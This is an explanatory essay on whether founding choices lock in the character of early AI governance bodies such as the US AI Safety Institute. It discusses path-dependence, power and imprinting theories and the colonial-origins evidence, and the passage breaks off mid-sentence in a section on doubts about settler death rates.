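# Do founding conditions lock in the character of early AI governance institutions?

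## The question and the institutions it concerns

AI governance institutions are the organisations and legal arrangements that set rules for artificial intelligence, check how AI systems behave, or decide who controls the companies that build them. Governments, standards bodies and companies have created most of them since 2018, often in a hurry. Their founders had to choose a legal basis, budget, mandate and first staff while the technology was changing quickly. Research on older institutions, from colonial administrations to government agencies, suggests that such early choices can affect an institution for a very long time, but it also includes many cases where the effects faded.

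The US AI Safety Institute illustrates the difficulty. The Biden administration announced it on 1 November 2023, according to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and standards. In its founding announcement, the Department of Commerce (2023) gave the institute the lead on "AI safety and trust" across the government, including developing standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and providing places where researchers could evaluate new risks. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It was renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after a presidential order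 of September 2026. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that the order directed every federal department to replace "AI" with "SI" or "superintelligence".

Of the two renamings, only the first substantially changed the centre's mandate. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) set out a mandate that no longer included authenticating AI-generated content. It made the centre industry's main point of contact in the government and instructed it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, assess foreign systems, and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. The mandate now on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page repeats the 2025 text almost word for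 word, with "SI" in place of "AI". However, the line of command appears to have shifted in 2026. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, cites two former officials as saying that the centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to an office of the White House.

Through all this the centre has remained a small unit of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, with $10 million a year. Observers disagree about whether its founding character has lasted. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the 2025 change as a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (quoted in MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Carvao (2025) saw a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competitiveness. The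 continued testing supports Carson's view, while Carvao's fits a March 2026 presentation in which NIST (2026) listed the spread of AI through the US economy first among the centre's focus areas and also included competition with China. Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete, and the disagreement is partly about what "mission" means.

### Terms

*Founding conditions* are the circumstances and choices that shape an institution at its creation: its legal basis, mandate, funding, members, first staff and rules for amendment. An institution's *character* is its purpose, whom it answers to and how it works. It does not include the institution's name or the mere fact that it still exists. By this definition, an informal reporting line to the White House matters more than either new name.

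*Persistence* means a measurable effect of an early condition on a later state, whatever the mechanism and however hard the effect would be to undo. *Path dependence* is a process in which early events change which later outcomes are likely or feasible. *Lock-in* is the strong case, in which leaving the early choice is so difficult that it rarely happens even when something better is available. Suppose a committee adopts a clumsy definition of "AI system", and forty later documents borrow it. If the borrowing makes revision harder, and so less likely, the process is path-dependent. It is lock-in only if a clearly better definition is available and the committee keeps the old one because rewriting forty documents would take too much work.

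Definitions of persistence vary. In his *Nobel Lecture*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2025) uses "institutional persistence" only for institutions that keep their initial form, and "path dependence" for those that change in ways that depend strongly on where they began. In that narrower sense, the US institute's mandate has not persisted. The institute's history could still be path-dependent, because an administration hostile to its predecessor's approach kept the existing unit inside NIST when it could have abolished it or started a new one elsewhere.

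A *critical juncture* is a short period in which institutional choices are unusually open and their effects unusually lasting. The idea comes from historical institutionalism, a school of political science that explains present institutions by the order of past events. Capoccia and Kelemen's *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007) describes the underlying model, in which brief phases of flux, when larger change is possible, occasionally interrupt long stretches of stability. Definitions differ, but Capoccia's *Critical Junctures* finds that all of them involve events in the distant past, usually packed into a short time, that had a crucial effect on much later outcomes. This makes the term awkward to apply to the present. An observer in 2026 can see that choices about AI are open but can't yet see whether their effects will be unusually lasting, so calling the present a critical juncture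 is partly a prediction.

### Four things that may last

When people say that an institution has lasted, they may mean that the body survives, that its formal design survives, that it still does the same work, or that its early effects persist. An institution often lasts in some of these senses but not others.

The Mercers' Company of London received a royal charter in 1394 as a guild of cloth merchants. It still exists, but its main business today is charity rather than the cloth trade.

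A formal power can also remain in the rules long after anyone uses it. A bill in the British Parliament becomes law only with the monarch's assent, as it did in the Middle Ages, yet no monarch has refused assent since 1708. Someone who read only the rules would conclude that the monarch holds a veto over legislation.

An institution's work can continue under another body after the institution is gone. Until the mid-1940s, the International Commission for Air Navigation looked after the common international rules for aircraft crossing borders. A new convention then replaced it with the International Civil Aviation Organization, now a United Nations agency (Schiff, 2026, *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*).

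An institution's effects can outlast both the institution and the conditions that led to its founding. During the First World War, Britain set up a Central Control Board to keep munitions workers sober, and its measures included closing pubs in the afternoon. Parliament wound up the board in 1921 but wrote an afternoon break into peacetime law, and English pubs kept closing on weekday afternoons until 1988.

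Many studies of founding conditions measure only one of the four things that can last: the body, its formal design, its purposes or its effects. Economists who study colonial rule mostly measure effects, such as incomes centuries after the colonial institution disappeared. Political scientists who count the years until an agency closes measure the survival of the body. An agency's long life is not evidence that its purposes last, and a lasting effect on incomes is weak evidence about whether anyone could have reformed the institution while it existed. The US institute has survived for three years with part of its formal design intact. Its testing continues for somewhat different purposes, and it is far too early to identify lasting effects.

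### Three families of institution

An *AI safety institute* is a government technical body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, whatever its current name. Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023, around the time of the first international AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted. Japan, Canada and South Korea followed in 2024. The institutes examine, among other things, whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon, and they develop methods for such tests. The American institute relies on voluntary agreements with developers for much of this work. The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, has about eight times its budget, and the two have worked on joint projects. The institutes' shared forum has also dropped "safety" from its name, and NIST now lists it as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement,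 Evaluation, and Science.

Standards bodies write technical documents that set out agreed ways for companies to do things, such as manage an AI system's risks or document its training data. The main international committee on AI, run jointly by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, dates from 2017. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up their own joint committee in 2021, and NIST published a voluntary framework for managing AI risk in 2023. A 2026 NIST report lists terminology, testing methods, risk management, security and transparency among the areas that urgently need standards. Companies are generally free to ignore standards, but the European Union's AI Act gives some of them more force. The Act presumes that a company meets its requirements if the company follows the European standards officially recognised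 for that purpose, so a committee's wording can affect how companies comply with the law.

The third family consists of governance arrangements inside the companies. A company's charter states its purpose and, together with the ownership structure, determines who appoints the directors and who can dismiss the chief executive. Most firms use a standard form, but some AI developers chose unusual ones because their founders thought ordinary shareholder control was unsafe for this technology. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, added a profit-making arm in 2019 and reorganised again in 2025. Anthropic's founders set it up in 2021 as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, and later gave a separate trust the power to elect some of the directors. These arrangements are private law, so changing them doesn't require a legislative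 vote, although investors, courts and state attorneys general may have a say.

### Will the early choices last?

One answer is that AI has opened a critical juncture and that decisions made now will bind those who come later. Acemoglu makes the broadest version of this argument. His work with Simon Johnson and James Robinson traced differences in wealth among former colonies to institutions that formed under European rule. In his lecture, he compares colonisation with two other disruptions, nineteenth-century industrialisation and AI today. He argues that all three amplify differences that used to matter less. Local diseases mattered far more to a region's institutions once Europeans without immunity arrived, because disease affected where they could settle and so what kind of rule they established. Institutional differences between countries mattered much more for prosperity once there were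 factories and railways to adopt or resist. With AI, regulation and incentives could steer the technology towards replacing workers or making them more productive, and modest differences between countries could again grow large.

This is weaker as a forecast about AI agencies than it may sound. Acemoglu writes only that AI "can even be interpreted as a critical juncture". By institutions he means a society's property rights, courts and distribution of political power, which are on a different scale from a testing unit with $10 million a year. In his account, a juncture does not fix the direction of change, since the same shock may improve institutions in one country and wreck them in another. He also calls the causes of persistence "still understudied" and lists whether initial conditions have lasting effects as a question for future research.

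Nagar and Eaves (2026), in *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, apply the idea to governments. Their model is the Black Death, which made labour scarce across Europe. Lords in the east used their power to hold wages down and lords in the west did not, so serfdom hardened in the east and weakened in the west. They expect AI to widen gaps between governments in a similar way, for four reasons. First, AI affects many sectors, each differently. Second, it moves faster than law, so older rules determine the first response. American social media platforms, for example, at first took down deepfakes reported as copyright violations but left up those reported as breaches of privacy, because existing statutes covered only copyright. Third, access is very unequal, with the United States and China holding over 80 percent of the world's AI supercomputer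 performance. Fourth, governments disagree about what AI is. British ministers worried about large-scale harm and built a testing institute, while the United Arab Emirates saw a route to industrial growth and appointed a minister for AI. Nagar and Eaves argue that institutions will diverge further the faster AI advances and the more concentrated it stays.

The disagreement over what AI is bears most directly on founding conditions, because it ties a new body's purpose to its founders' beliefs. Nagar and Eaves do not ask whether that purpose survives a change of government, and the American case gives some reason to doubt that it does. They focus mainly on how existing states adapt. They advise governments to gather data and plan for several scenarios, which assumes that there is still time to change course.

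In *Foundations for the future*, Stix (2021) argued that new AI institutions would be difficult to change once established and would constrain or speed up later governance. In a crisis, governments tend to use existing institutions because that is quicker than building new ones. Founding members of a coordinating body would also gain a first-mover advantage by setting its initial direction, and its voting rules could determine how quickly it could adapt later. She thought this mattered more because experts disagreed about where AI was heading, so founders would have to design for a future they could not predict. Few dedicated AI bodies existed in 2021 to test these claims against, and Stix relied on general scholarship about institutions. She also observed that building a new institution may be cheaper than restructuring an old one. That supports the claim that old bodies are hard to change,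 but it weakens the conclusion that societies get stuck with them, because a government may be able to build a replacement.

The contrary view is that young institutions are easy to remake and that claims of deep persistence are overstated. The US institute, for example, was given a new name and a substantially new mandate in a single announcement nineteen months after its founding. Schiff adds that governments reacted fairly quickly to the arrival of generative AI, reworking the European Union's AI Act while it was still in draft and launching several national safety institutes. There have been larger reversals in history, including one in Acemoglu's own lecture. By the end of the nineteenth century, a few giant companies dominated American industry and were gaining political power. They might have closed the economy to newcomers, as leading families had done in medieval Venice, but reformers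 won antitrust laws, a central bank and a federal income tax.

Doubts about the colonial research support the same conclusion. Critics argue that many of its statistical results are weaker than they look, because neighbouring places resemble one another for many reasons. Even on Acemoglu's figures, 41 percent of the variation in how well former colonies now uphold the rule of law may have colonial roots, which leaves more than half to other causes.

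But quick change in the first three years is weak evidence about the next thirty. Lock-in usually builds up as people come to depend on a choice, and few people yet depend on the wording of the US institute's mandate. A standard that thousands of companies have built into their products is harder to change than a small office that a cabinet secretary can rename. Schiff expects major revisions of the AI Act to be harder now that it is law, and leaves open whether large institutions will keep pace with AI or fall into "problematic path dependencies".

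## Theories of why founding choices last or fade

A founding choice can last because dependence on it grows, because it suits whoever has the power to change it, or because the first staff turned it into habit. Other research explains how an institution can keep its founding form while its character changes. These theories lead to different expectations about a three-year-old institution.

### Increasing returns

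A process has increasing returns when each step along a path makes the next step along it more attractive compared with the alternatives. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, the political scientist Pierson (2000) explains the idea with a very large urn that starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. Nobody can predict the final mix, but in every run the proportions settle down, and the early draws influence them most.

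Suppose the first three draws are all red, which happens in a quarter of runs. The urn then holds four red balls and one black, and red's expected share in the long run is 80 percent, the same as its current share. The next draw has a four in five chance of raising red's share by about 3 points and a one in five chance of lowering it by about 13, so on average the share doesn't change. If the urn starts with 50 balls of each colour instead, three early reds leave 53 red balls and 50 black, for an expected share of about 51 percent. Black still ends up ahead in nearly four out of ten of these runs, compared with one in sixteen for the small urn.

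So the same three draws matter far more in an almost empty urn than in a well-filled one. Likewise, a founding choice should matter more where little exists already. A committee defining a term for the first time is like the almost empty urn. The US AI Safety Institute was closer to the well-filled one, because it began inside an agency founded in 1901 and inherited that agency's legal powers, pay rules and working habits.

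In this simple urn, an early lead lasts but does not grow on average, and any split can become permanent. Stronger feedback produces a single winner. If the chance of drawing a colour were proportional to the square of its count, four reds against one black would give red a 94 percent chance on the next draw, and one colour would eventually fill almost the whole urn. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the economic historian David (1985) relied on a mathematical result like this by the economist Brian Arthur and colleagues. Under that result, one option is certain to dominate eventually, but it is impossible to predict at the start which one.

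Arthur traced such feedback in technology to four conditions: high set-up costs, learning through use, benefits from using what others use, and expectations about which option will win. Pierson, following the economist Douglass North, argues that institutions often meet all four. A shared method for testing AI models could also meet them. Building the first secure test facility is expensive, and testers get better at the methods they use. A company saves effort if its customers and regulators accept the same test, and anyone who expects one test to prevail has a reason to adopt it early.

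#### The QWERTY keyboard and its critics

The standard case is the typewriter keyboard layout. As David tells it, the Milwaukee printer Christopher Sholes rearranged his machine's keys by trial and error to stop the metal arms that carried the letters from jamming. The gun maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873 and completed the QWERTY layout, but sold few machines. There were probably not many more than 5,000 in the United States at the start of the 1880s. Other mechanisms soon avoided the jamming, and the main row on some rival typewriters held ten letters that could spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of those rival machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

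David begins with touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and was adapted by its teachers to Remington's QWERTY keyboard. Typists' skills had to match their machines. Each employer who bought a QWERTY machine made QWERTY training more valuable, and each typist who took the training made the machines more useful to other employers. Retraining typists was expensive, while refitting machines was becoming cheap, so manufacturers adapted to the typists. David calls these conditions technical interrelatedness, economies of scale and the near-irreversibility of investment.

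David argued that the industry had settled on the wrong keyboard because a better one existed, the layout August Dvorak had patented in the 1930s. He cited US Navy experiments of the 1940s in which faster typing repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis tracked down the Navy's report and described its flaws in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996). Fourteen typists had switched to Dvorak's keyboard and become 75 percent faster, while 18 others had received more QWERTY training and become 28 percent faster. But the report compared single tests at the start and end for the Dvorak group, and averages of four tests for the QWERTY group. The averaging at the start alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak, then a naval officer with an interest in promoting his patent, appears to have run the experiment himself.

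A more careful test for the US government in the 1950s favoured QWERTY over Dvorak's keyboard. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, before they could type on Dvorak's keyboard at their old speeds. They then improved more slowly than ten typists of similar skill who practised on QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis also found that rival keyboards had done well in the speed contests of the late 1880s, and concluded that QWERTY won because no clearly better keyboard appeared. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, supports them on a related point, finding that each member of the QWERTY family of layouts was a highly efficient adaptation to its users' needs.

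David (2000) replies in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* that path dependence is distinct from market failure. A process can depend on its history without ending badly, he argues, and only empirical research can show how much of the economy works this way. Liebowitz and Margolis expect investors to back an option that is better in the long run, because patents and capital markets let them profit from it. Pierson argues that this correction is mostly missing for institutions, since nobody can patent a better system of courts or raise venture capital to build one.

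The keyboard remains a weak example of lock-in, though both replies are reasonable, because the evidence that a better layout was available is poor. The 1950s test does support part of the theory, since typists who switched layouts needed more than 100 hours to get back to their old speed. Railway gauge shows more clearly how lock-in works. According to the Economic History Association's encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence*, new railways have nearly always adopted the gauge of the lines they connect to, even when their engineers preferred another. There is little reason to convert an existing line unless neighbouring lines are converted too.

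#### Why politics may be more prone to it

Pierson argues that increasing returns are at least as common in politics as in markets, and harder to reverse. Citizens can't usually opt out of a law the way dissatisfied customers can switch sellers. Government agencies seldom face competitors that could put them out of business, and their results are hard to measure, so mistakes can go unnoticed for a long time. The drawbacks of a reform also tend to arrive before the next election and the benefits after it. Pierson quotes Ronald Reagan's budget director, who in 1981 dismissed Social Security's long-term finances as "some other guy's problem".

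His evidence on survival is less decisive than his argument. It comes from the political scientist Theda Skocpol, who tracked 58 American voluntary associations that had at some point enrolled at least 1 percent of the population, or half that for groups open to only one sex. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above the threshold for at least five decades, and ten were still above it at the end of the 1990s. That is impressive for organisations that people were free to leave. But the list includes only groups that had already become very large, and it measures membership, so it is weak evidence that their purposes lasted.

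Pierson also notes an important exception. A government can order everybody to switch at once, as Britain did when it adopted metric units, and so solve a coordination problem that a market might never solve. He regards this as a modest case because switching was fairly cheap, and even this switch is incomplete, since British road signs still give distances in miles.

The mechanism should therefore be strong where many people have made large investments that fit one rule and no single authority can move them all together. It should be weak where an institution has few users, or where its users could work equally well under a different rule. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, complains that the term "path dependence" has spread to almost any process where someone can claim to find increasing returns, so a test is needed. David draws one from probability theory, under which a system is not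 path-dependent if its past eventually stops affecting it, however it began. If agencies with very different founding designs grow more alike as they age, or if old and widely used rules prove as easy to amend as new ones, increasing returns are not holding the founding choices in place.

### Power

Increasing returns can keep an institution in place even if everyone involved would prefer another. More often, somebody benefits from the existing one and can defend it. In his lecture, Acemoglu describes a cycle that rests on two kinds of power. Laws and constitutions give groups formal power, such as votes and vetoes. Wealth and organisation give them informal power, such as the ability to sway legislators or threaten unrest. Together, these determine a society's economic rules and its next political institutions, and the economic rules influence who has resources in the next period. A group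 that starts with more power can therefore use it to keep its advantage.

*Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions and Clubs*, by Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, sets out the formal theory. It starts from the fact that today's decisions set the rules for making tomorrow's, so anyone considering a reform must ask what further changes it would make possible. In a later essay, *Institutional Change and Institutional Persistence* (2020), the three economists use the term "institutional stasis" for the most extreme form of persistence, in which an institution does not change at all. In the simplest case, stasis occurs because the people in power like the current arrangement best. But it can also occur when they would prefer a different one, which the economists call strategic stability.

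Suppose a few companies control a standards committee. Under the present arrangement, A, they write the rules alone and gain 5 a year. Under B, they would share votes with consumer groups, the public would trust the standard more, and the companies would gain 7. Under C, the consumer groups would be in charge and the companies would gain only 2. But B would give the consumer groups enough votes to move permanently to C a year later.

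Let the companies' discount factor be 0.9, meaning that they value a gain next year at 90 percent of the same gain now. The value of staying at A is

5 + 0.9 × 5 + 0.9² × 5 + … = 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50.

The value of moving is one year of B and then C for ever:

7 + 0.9 × 2 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 7 + 18 = 25.

The companies stay at A, although they would be better off at B if it lasted. A permanent B would be worth 70 to them.

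This result depends on how much the companies care about the future and how soon the second change can happen. If they cared much less about the future, with a discount factor below 0.4, they would take the extra 2 now and accept the consequences. Short-sightedness makes reform more likely here because the losses come later. In Pierson's account it protects the status quo, because politicians avoid reforms that bring losses early. If the consumer groups could not move to C for nine years, B would be worth slightly more than 50 and the companies would agree to it. A rule that made B hard to alter could therefore make the first reform easier, even though people usually think of entrenchment as an obstacle to reform.

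People in power may also entrench an institution because they expect to lose office. Pierson takes this argument from the political scientist Terry Moe. An agency's founders know that their opponents may one day run the government, and often they can keep opponents from controlling the agency only by giving up control themselves. They may therefore choose a structure that nobody can easily direct, even if it works less well. If this is right, legal protection should be strong where founders feared their successors and had the votes to protect the agency from them. A unit that a minister creates by announcement has very little protection of this kind.

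Informal power matters as well as formal rules. *Persistence of Power Elites and Institutions*, a working paper by Acemoglu and Robinson that became a journal article in 2008, models a conflict between landowners, who want a labour system that holds wages down by force, and workers, who want a competitive labour market. Democracy gives the workers more formal power, but the landowners can make up for some or all of their loss by spending more on informal power, through lobbying or paramilitary forces. This is easier for them than for the workers because they are few and each has a lot to gain. In the simplest version of the model, the two effects cancel out, and the repressive labour system is as likely after democratisation as before. In another version, democracy survives but still produces the policies that landowners want.

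A reform can replace an institution's formal design while the same people continue to get their way, so judging it by its charter can be misleading. A change in the rules is also a poor test of the theory unless somebody measures who benefits before and after.

Power should preserve a founding choice when the group that benefits from it also controls the means of changing it. Strategic stability also requires that the group cares about the future and cannot trust the people a reform would empower. If a new group takes over and the institution soon changes to suit it, the founders' choice lasted only as long as their power. If the institution stays the same even though no powerful group gains from it or fears reform, something other than power must be preserving it.

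The theory allows for frequent change, and Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin stress in their essay that most institutions are in constant flux. Acemoglu uses Guatemala and Costa Rica, which were once part of the same colonial territory, to illustrate how change can depend on its starting point. Both changed a great deal after independence, but Guatemala became much more repressive, partly because the two had begun with different farm sizes and Indigenous populations.

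### Imprinting

Some features of an organisation last even though changing them would be easy and nobody powerful would object. The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe drew attention to them in *Social Structure and Organizations* (1965), observing that organisations of the same type tend to appear in waves and that those from one wave still resemble each other decades later. In American industries that formed before the factory, unpaid family members still did a noticeable share of the work in the mid-twentieth century. Industries that formed later relied more on clerks and trained professionals.

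Founders generally build an organisation with the technology, sources of money and kinds of workers available at the time, and they follow the prevailing idea of what a proper organisation looks like. The first staff work out routines that suit those conditions. They then hire people who fit in, and the newcomers learn the routines as the way things are done, so the routines remain after the original conditions disappear.

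Organisational researchers call this imprinting, though Stinchcombe did not. The word comes from the study of animal behaviour, where it describes how a newly hatched gosling becomes attached to the first moving thing it sees. *Imprinting* (2013), a review of the research on organisations by Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik, defines the term more strictly. An organisation must go through a short period of unusual openness to influence, take on features that reflect its surroundings at that time, and keep those features after the surroundings have changed considerably.

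The last part rules out many apparent cases. A laboratory that began with academic researchers and still employs them may do so because they remain the best people for the job. Stinchcombe listed continued efficiency among the reasons old forms last, along with tradition, vested interests and a lack of competition. To find an imprint, a researcher has to compare organisations that now face the same conditions but began under different ones. If they behave alike, there is no imprint. The researcher also has to include organisations that closed, since the survivors may be those whose founding features happened to suit later conditions.

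Marquis and Tilcsik also argue that an organisation can go through more than one sensitive period. A merger, a crisis or a new mandate can open it to influence again, and a later imprint may cover an earlier one without removing it. On this view, the US institute's change of mandate in 2025 could matter as much as its founding, particularly if many of its staff changed too.

Imprints should be strongest where the first staff stay for a long time, choose their own successors and face little pressure to imitate other organisations. Rapid turnover should weaken them, but an institution run largely by AI systems might lack that safeguard. A study of Silicon Valley start-ups offers some of the best evidence on how far an imprint outlasts the people who made it. Stinchcombe's essay also argued that new organisations fail more often than old ones, because their members must learn unfamiliar roles,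 work with strangers and win the trust of outsiders. A new institution may therefore close within a few years, before its founding culture has had much effect.

### Layering, drift and conversion

Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen argued in *Beyond Continuity* (2005), a volume they edited on political economies, that slow changes can add up to a transformation without any dramatic break. They objected to the idea, which theories of persistence can suggest, that an institution either stays as it was or breaks down in a crisis. Three of the forms of slow change they describe are especially relevant to founding conditions because the original rules stay in place in each.

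In *layering*, reformers who cannot repeal a rule add new ones on top of it. A government that cannot abolish a public pension may introduce subsidised private accounts beside it. If younger workers put most of their savings in those accounts, the public scheme becomes less important each year, although nobody has voted to cut it.

*Drift* occurs when a rule stays the same while the world around it changes. The US federal minimum wage reached $7.25 an hour in July 2009 and was still $7.25 in 2025, while prices rose by about half, so its purchasing power fell by about a third without any amendment. Drift can also broaden a rule about AI. Suppose a law covers every model trained with more than a fixed amount of computation. As computing gets cheaper, more developers will exceed that amount, and a rule meant for a few giant companies will come to cover many ordinary ones.

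*Conversion* turns an existing institution to a new purpose. Thelen's own research on German apprenticeships provides a well-known example. A conservative government passed the founding law in 1897 to strengthen independent craftsmen as a counterweight to the socialist labour movement. A century later, the training system was central to cooperation between employers and unions, which were part of the movement the law was meant to contain. Craft-based training persisted while its political purpose was reversed, so someone who looked only at its survival would miss the change.

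According to James Mahoney and Thelen's *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010), which of these happens depends on whether defenders of the status quo can veto a change in the rules and how much freedom people have in interpreting or enforcing the existing ones. Mahoney and Thelen expect layering where vetoes are strong and the rules leave little freedom. Strong vetoes with plenty of freedom tend to produce drift, since defenders can block an update while officials let the old rule lose its force. Where vetoes are weak, conversion is likely if people have plenty of freedom, but if the rules are strict, reformers will usually replace them.

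The US institute met the conditions under which the theory predicts conversion, because a cabinet secretary could rewrite its mandate without asking Congress and a general instruction to test models and develop guidelines can serve several purposes. The 2025 change was a conversion, but it happened suddenly, so the theory predicted the kind of change better than its speed.

This approach competes less directly with the other theories than they do with one another. High switching costs or strong vetoes may explain why reformers leave an institution's form alone and work on its content. The approach's weakness is that almost any history contains some continuity and some change, so a determined reader can find layering or drift nearly everywhere. To test it, a researcher must measure an institution's formal rules and its actual work separately. If the work changes only when the rules do, the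 rules are a good guide to the institution's character and the theory adds little.

### Predictions for a young institution

The theories differ on which founding features would last in a government body that is three years old, employs a few dozen people, exists by a minister's decision and works on something that politicians argue about.

| Theory | Prediction for such a body | What would count against it |
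|---|---|---|
| Increasing returns | Its founding design is still cheap to change, because few outsiders depend on it. Any test method or definition that many companies adopt should last longer than the body's mandate. | Its mandate proves hard to change while it still has few users, or companies drop its widely used methods as easily as its unused ones. |
| Power | Its purpose follows whoever controls the ministry. It keeps its founding purpose through a change of government only if the new leaders benefit from that purpose or fear what a reform would lead to. | A hostile government with full control, nothing to gain from the old purpose and nothing to fear from reform leaves the purpose alone for years. |
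| Imprinting | Working habits and professional standards outlast changes of name and mandate, provided that many of the first staff stay. | Habits change as soon as the mandate does, although the staff are the same, or the body soon works just like others founded under different conditions. |
| Layering, drift and conversion | With weak vetoes and a broadly worded mandate, conversion is more likely than closure. The body survives and its work acquires a new purpose. | New leaders close it and start afresh elsewhere, or its work stays the same until someone rewrites its formal rules. |

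## What studies of colonial rule found

Few AI institutions are more than ten years old, so researchers can't yet use them to study the effects of founding choices over generations. Colonial rule provides centuries of evidence. European powers imposed very different institutions on different places, often quickly, and most of those institutions have formally ended. If places that had different colonial institutions still differ today, and nothing else explains the difference, then those early institutions had lasting effects.

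The effect of colonial institutions is hard to isolate because colonisers did not choose at random where to impose them. They may have seized the most fertile land first, or recruited forced labour where people were already poor, in which case a modern income gap would reflect the soil or the earlier poverty. The best-known studies therefore look for something that influenced which institution a place got but should not otherwise affect its income today. Economists have used deaths from disease, the location of a boundary, the date of a conquest and a prince's failure to produce an heir.

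### Settler mortality and income

The most influential of these studies is *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), by Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson. They wanted to know how much of the income gap between countries comes from institutions, by which they meant mainly secure property rights and limits on government power. Rich countries have better institutions, but perhaps only because they can afford them. A third factor, such as climate, might explain both the wealth and the better institutions. Experts who rate institutions may also give higher marks to countries they know to be rich.

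An instrumental variable offers a way around these problems. It is a factor that shifts the supposed cause but affects the outcome in no other way, so if it goes together with differences in the outcome, the cause must have carried the effect. Acemoglu and colleagues used the death rates that Europeans faced in the colonies, and they proposed this chain:

mortality → settlement → early institutions → present institutions → present income

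Europeans settled in large numbers where they could survive, and they demanded the rights they knew from home. Early settlers in Australia, most of them former convicts, pressed a reluctant British government for jury trials, elections and freedom from arbitrary arrest. In places where many Europeans died, the colonial powers more often set up "extractive states", which transferred wealth to the coloniser and put few limits on officials. In the Belgian Congo of the 1920s and 1930s, taxes on Africans approached 60 percent of their income.

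Europeans at the time knew which places were deadly for settlers. In West Africa, 72 percent of the Sierra Leone Company's European settlers died in their first year, 1792–93. A British committee choosing where to send convicts rejected an island in the Gambia River because too many of them would die there, and Britain sent them to Australia instead.

The three economists took their death rates mostly from the historian Philip Curtin's figures for nineteenth-century soldiers, and from records of Catholic bishops for much of Latin America. They measured present institutions by a commercial firm's rating, from 0 to 10, of how safe foreign investments were from government seizure between 1985 and 1995. They had complete data for 64 former colonies.

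The calculation compares two slopes. In these data, doubling the death rate goes with a rating about 0.423 points lower. It also goes with a fall of about 0.397 in the logarithm of income per person, which means that income is about a third lower. If mortality affects income only through institutions, the lower rating must account for the whole fall in income, so the effect of one point on the rating is

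0.397 ÷ 0.423 = 0.94.

On this estimate, one extra point on the institutions rating multiplies a country's income by about 2.6. The underlying coefficient, measured in log income, has a standard error of 0.16 and a plausible range of roughly 0.6 to 1.3. Acemoglu and colleagues compare Nigeria, which scored 5.6, with Chile, which scored 7.8. The difference in institutions would produce about a sevenfold difference in income, while the actual gap was more than elevenfold. They treat seven as an upper bound because some of the difference in the ratings may be error.

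The calculation fails if the old death rates affect income in some other way. The obvious possibility is disease, which might have kept local people too sick to prosper as well as killing settlers. Acemoglu and colleagues answer that malaria and yellow fever, the main killers, were far less dangerous to adults who had grown up with them. In Bengal and Madras, local troops died at about 11 to 13 per thousand a year, and British troops at 70 to 170. When they controlled for the present extent of malaria, the estimate fell from 0.94 to 0.69 but remained statistically significant. Within Africa, however, the link between mortality and the rating was much weaker, and the effect on income was no longer significant.

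The link between early and present institutions, which matters most for the study of founding conditions, is fairly loose. Limits on executive power in 1900 account for 20 percent of the variation in the modern rating, though the two measures cover different things and every country that was still a colony in 1900 automatically got the lowest score for that year. Mortality accounts for 27 percent. Both figures are substantial for conditions a century or more old, but most of the variation has other causes. Acemoglu and colleagues write that their findings "do not imply that institutions today are predetermined by colonial policies", and they cite Japan after 1868 and South Korea in the 1960s as countries that gained from improving their institutions.

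"The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development" suggests three reasons why the early institutions lasted. First, limits on government are expensive to build, so a new elite that inherits them may keep them, while one that inherits an extractive state may prefer to exploit it. Second, a small elite gains more from extraction because each member gets a larger share, and colonial powers had often handed daily administration to a small local group. Third, people who have invested in skills or businesses that depend on secure property will defend it. The first reason concerns cost, the second concerns power, and the third resembles increasing returns. The historical examples mostly fit the second. Guatemala's rulers, for instance, brought back forced labour after independence to supply coffee growers, and it continued until 1945. But the statistical analysis does not separate the three.

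#### Doubts about the death rates

David Albouy (2012) checked the historical sources and found that only 28 of the 64 countries had death rates from within their own borders. Acemoglu and colleagues had assigned the other 36 rates from places they judged to have similar diseases.

Some of these assignments are hard to defend. Three rates come from French expeditions in what is now western Mali. The highest, 2,940 per thousand, comes from a yellow fever epidemic that killed about half of one force in two months of 1878. The economists multiplied the two-month death rate by six to get a yearly rate. They gave that rate to Mali, the second to Niger, and the third to five countries including Angola and Uganda, which are thousands of kilometres away. They based the rates for 16 Latin American countries on the deaths of 19 bishops, multiplying the bishops' death rate by 4.25 to match that of French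 soldiers fighting in Mexico.

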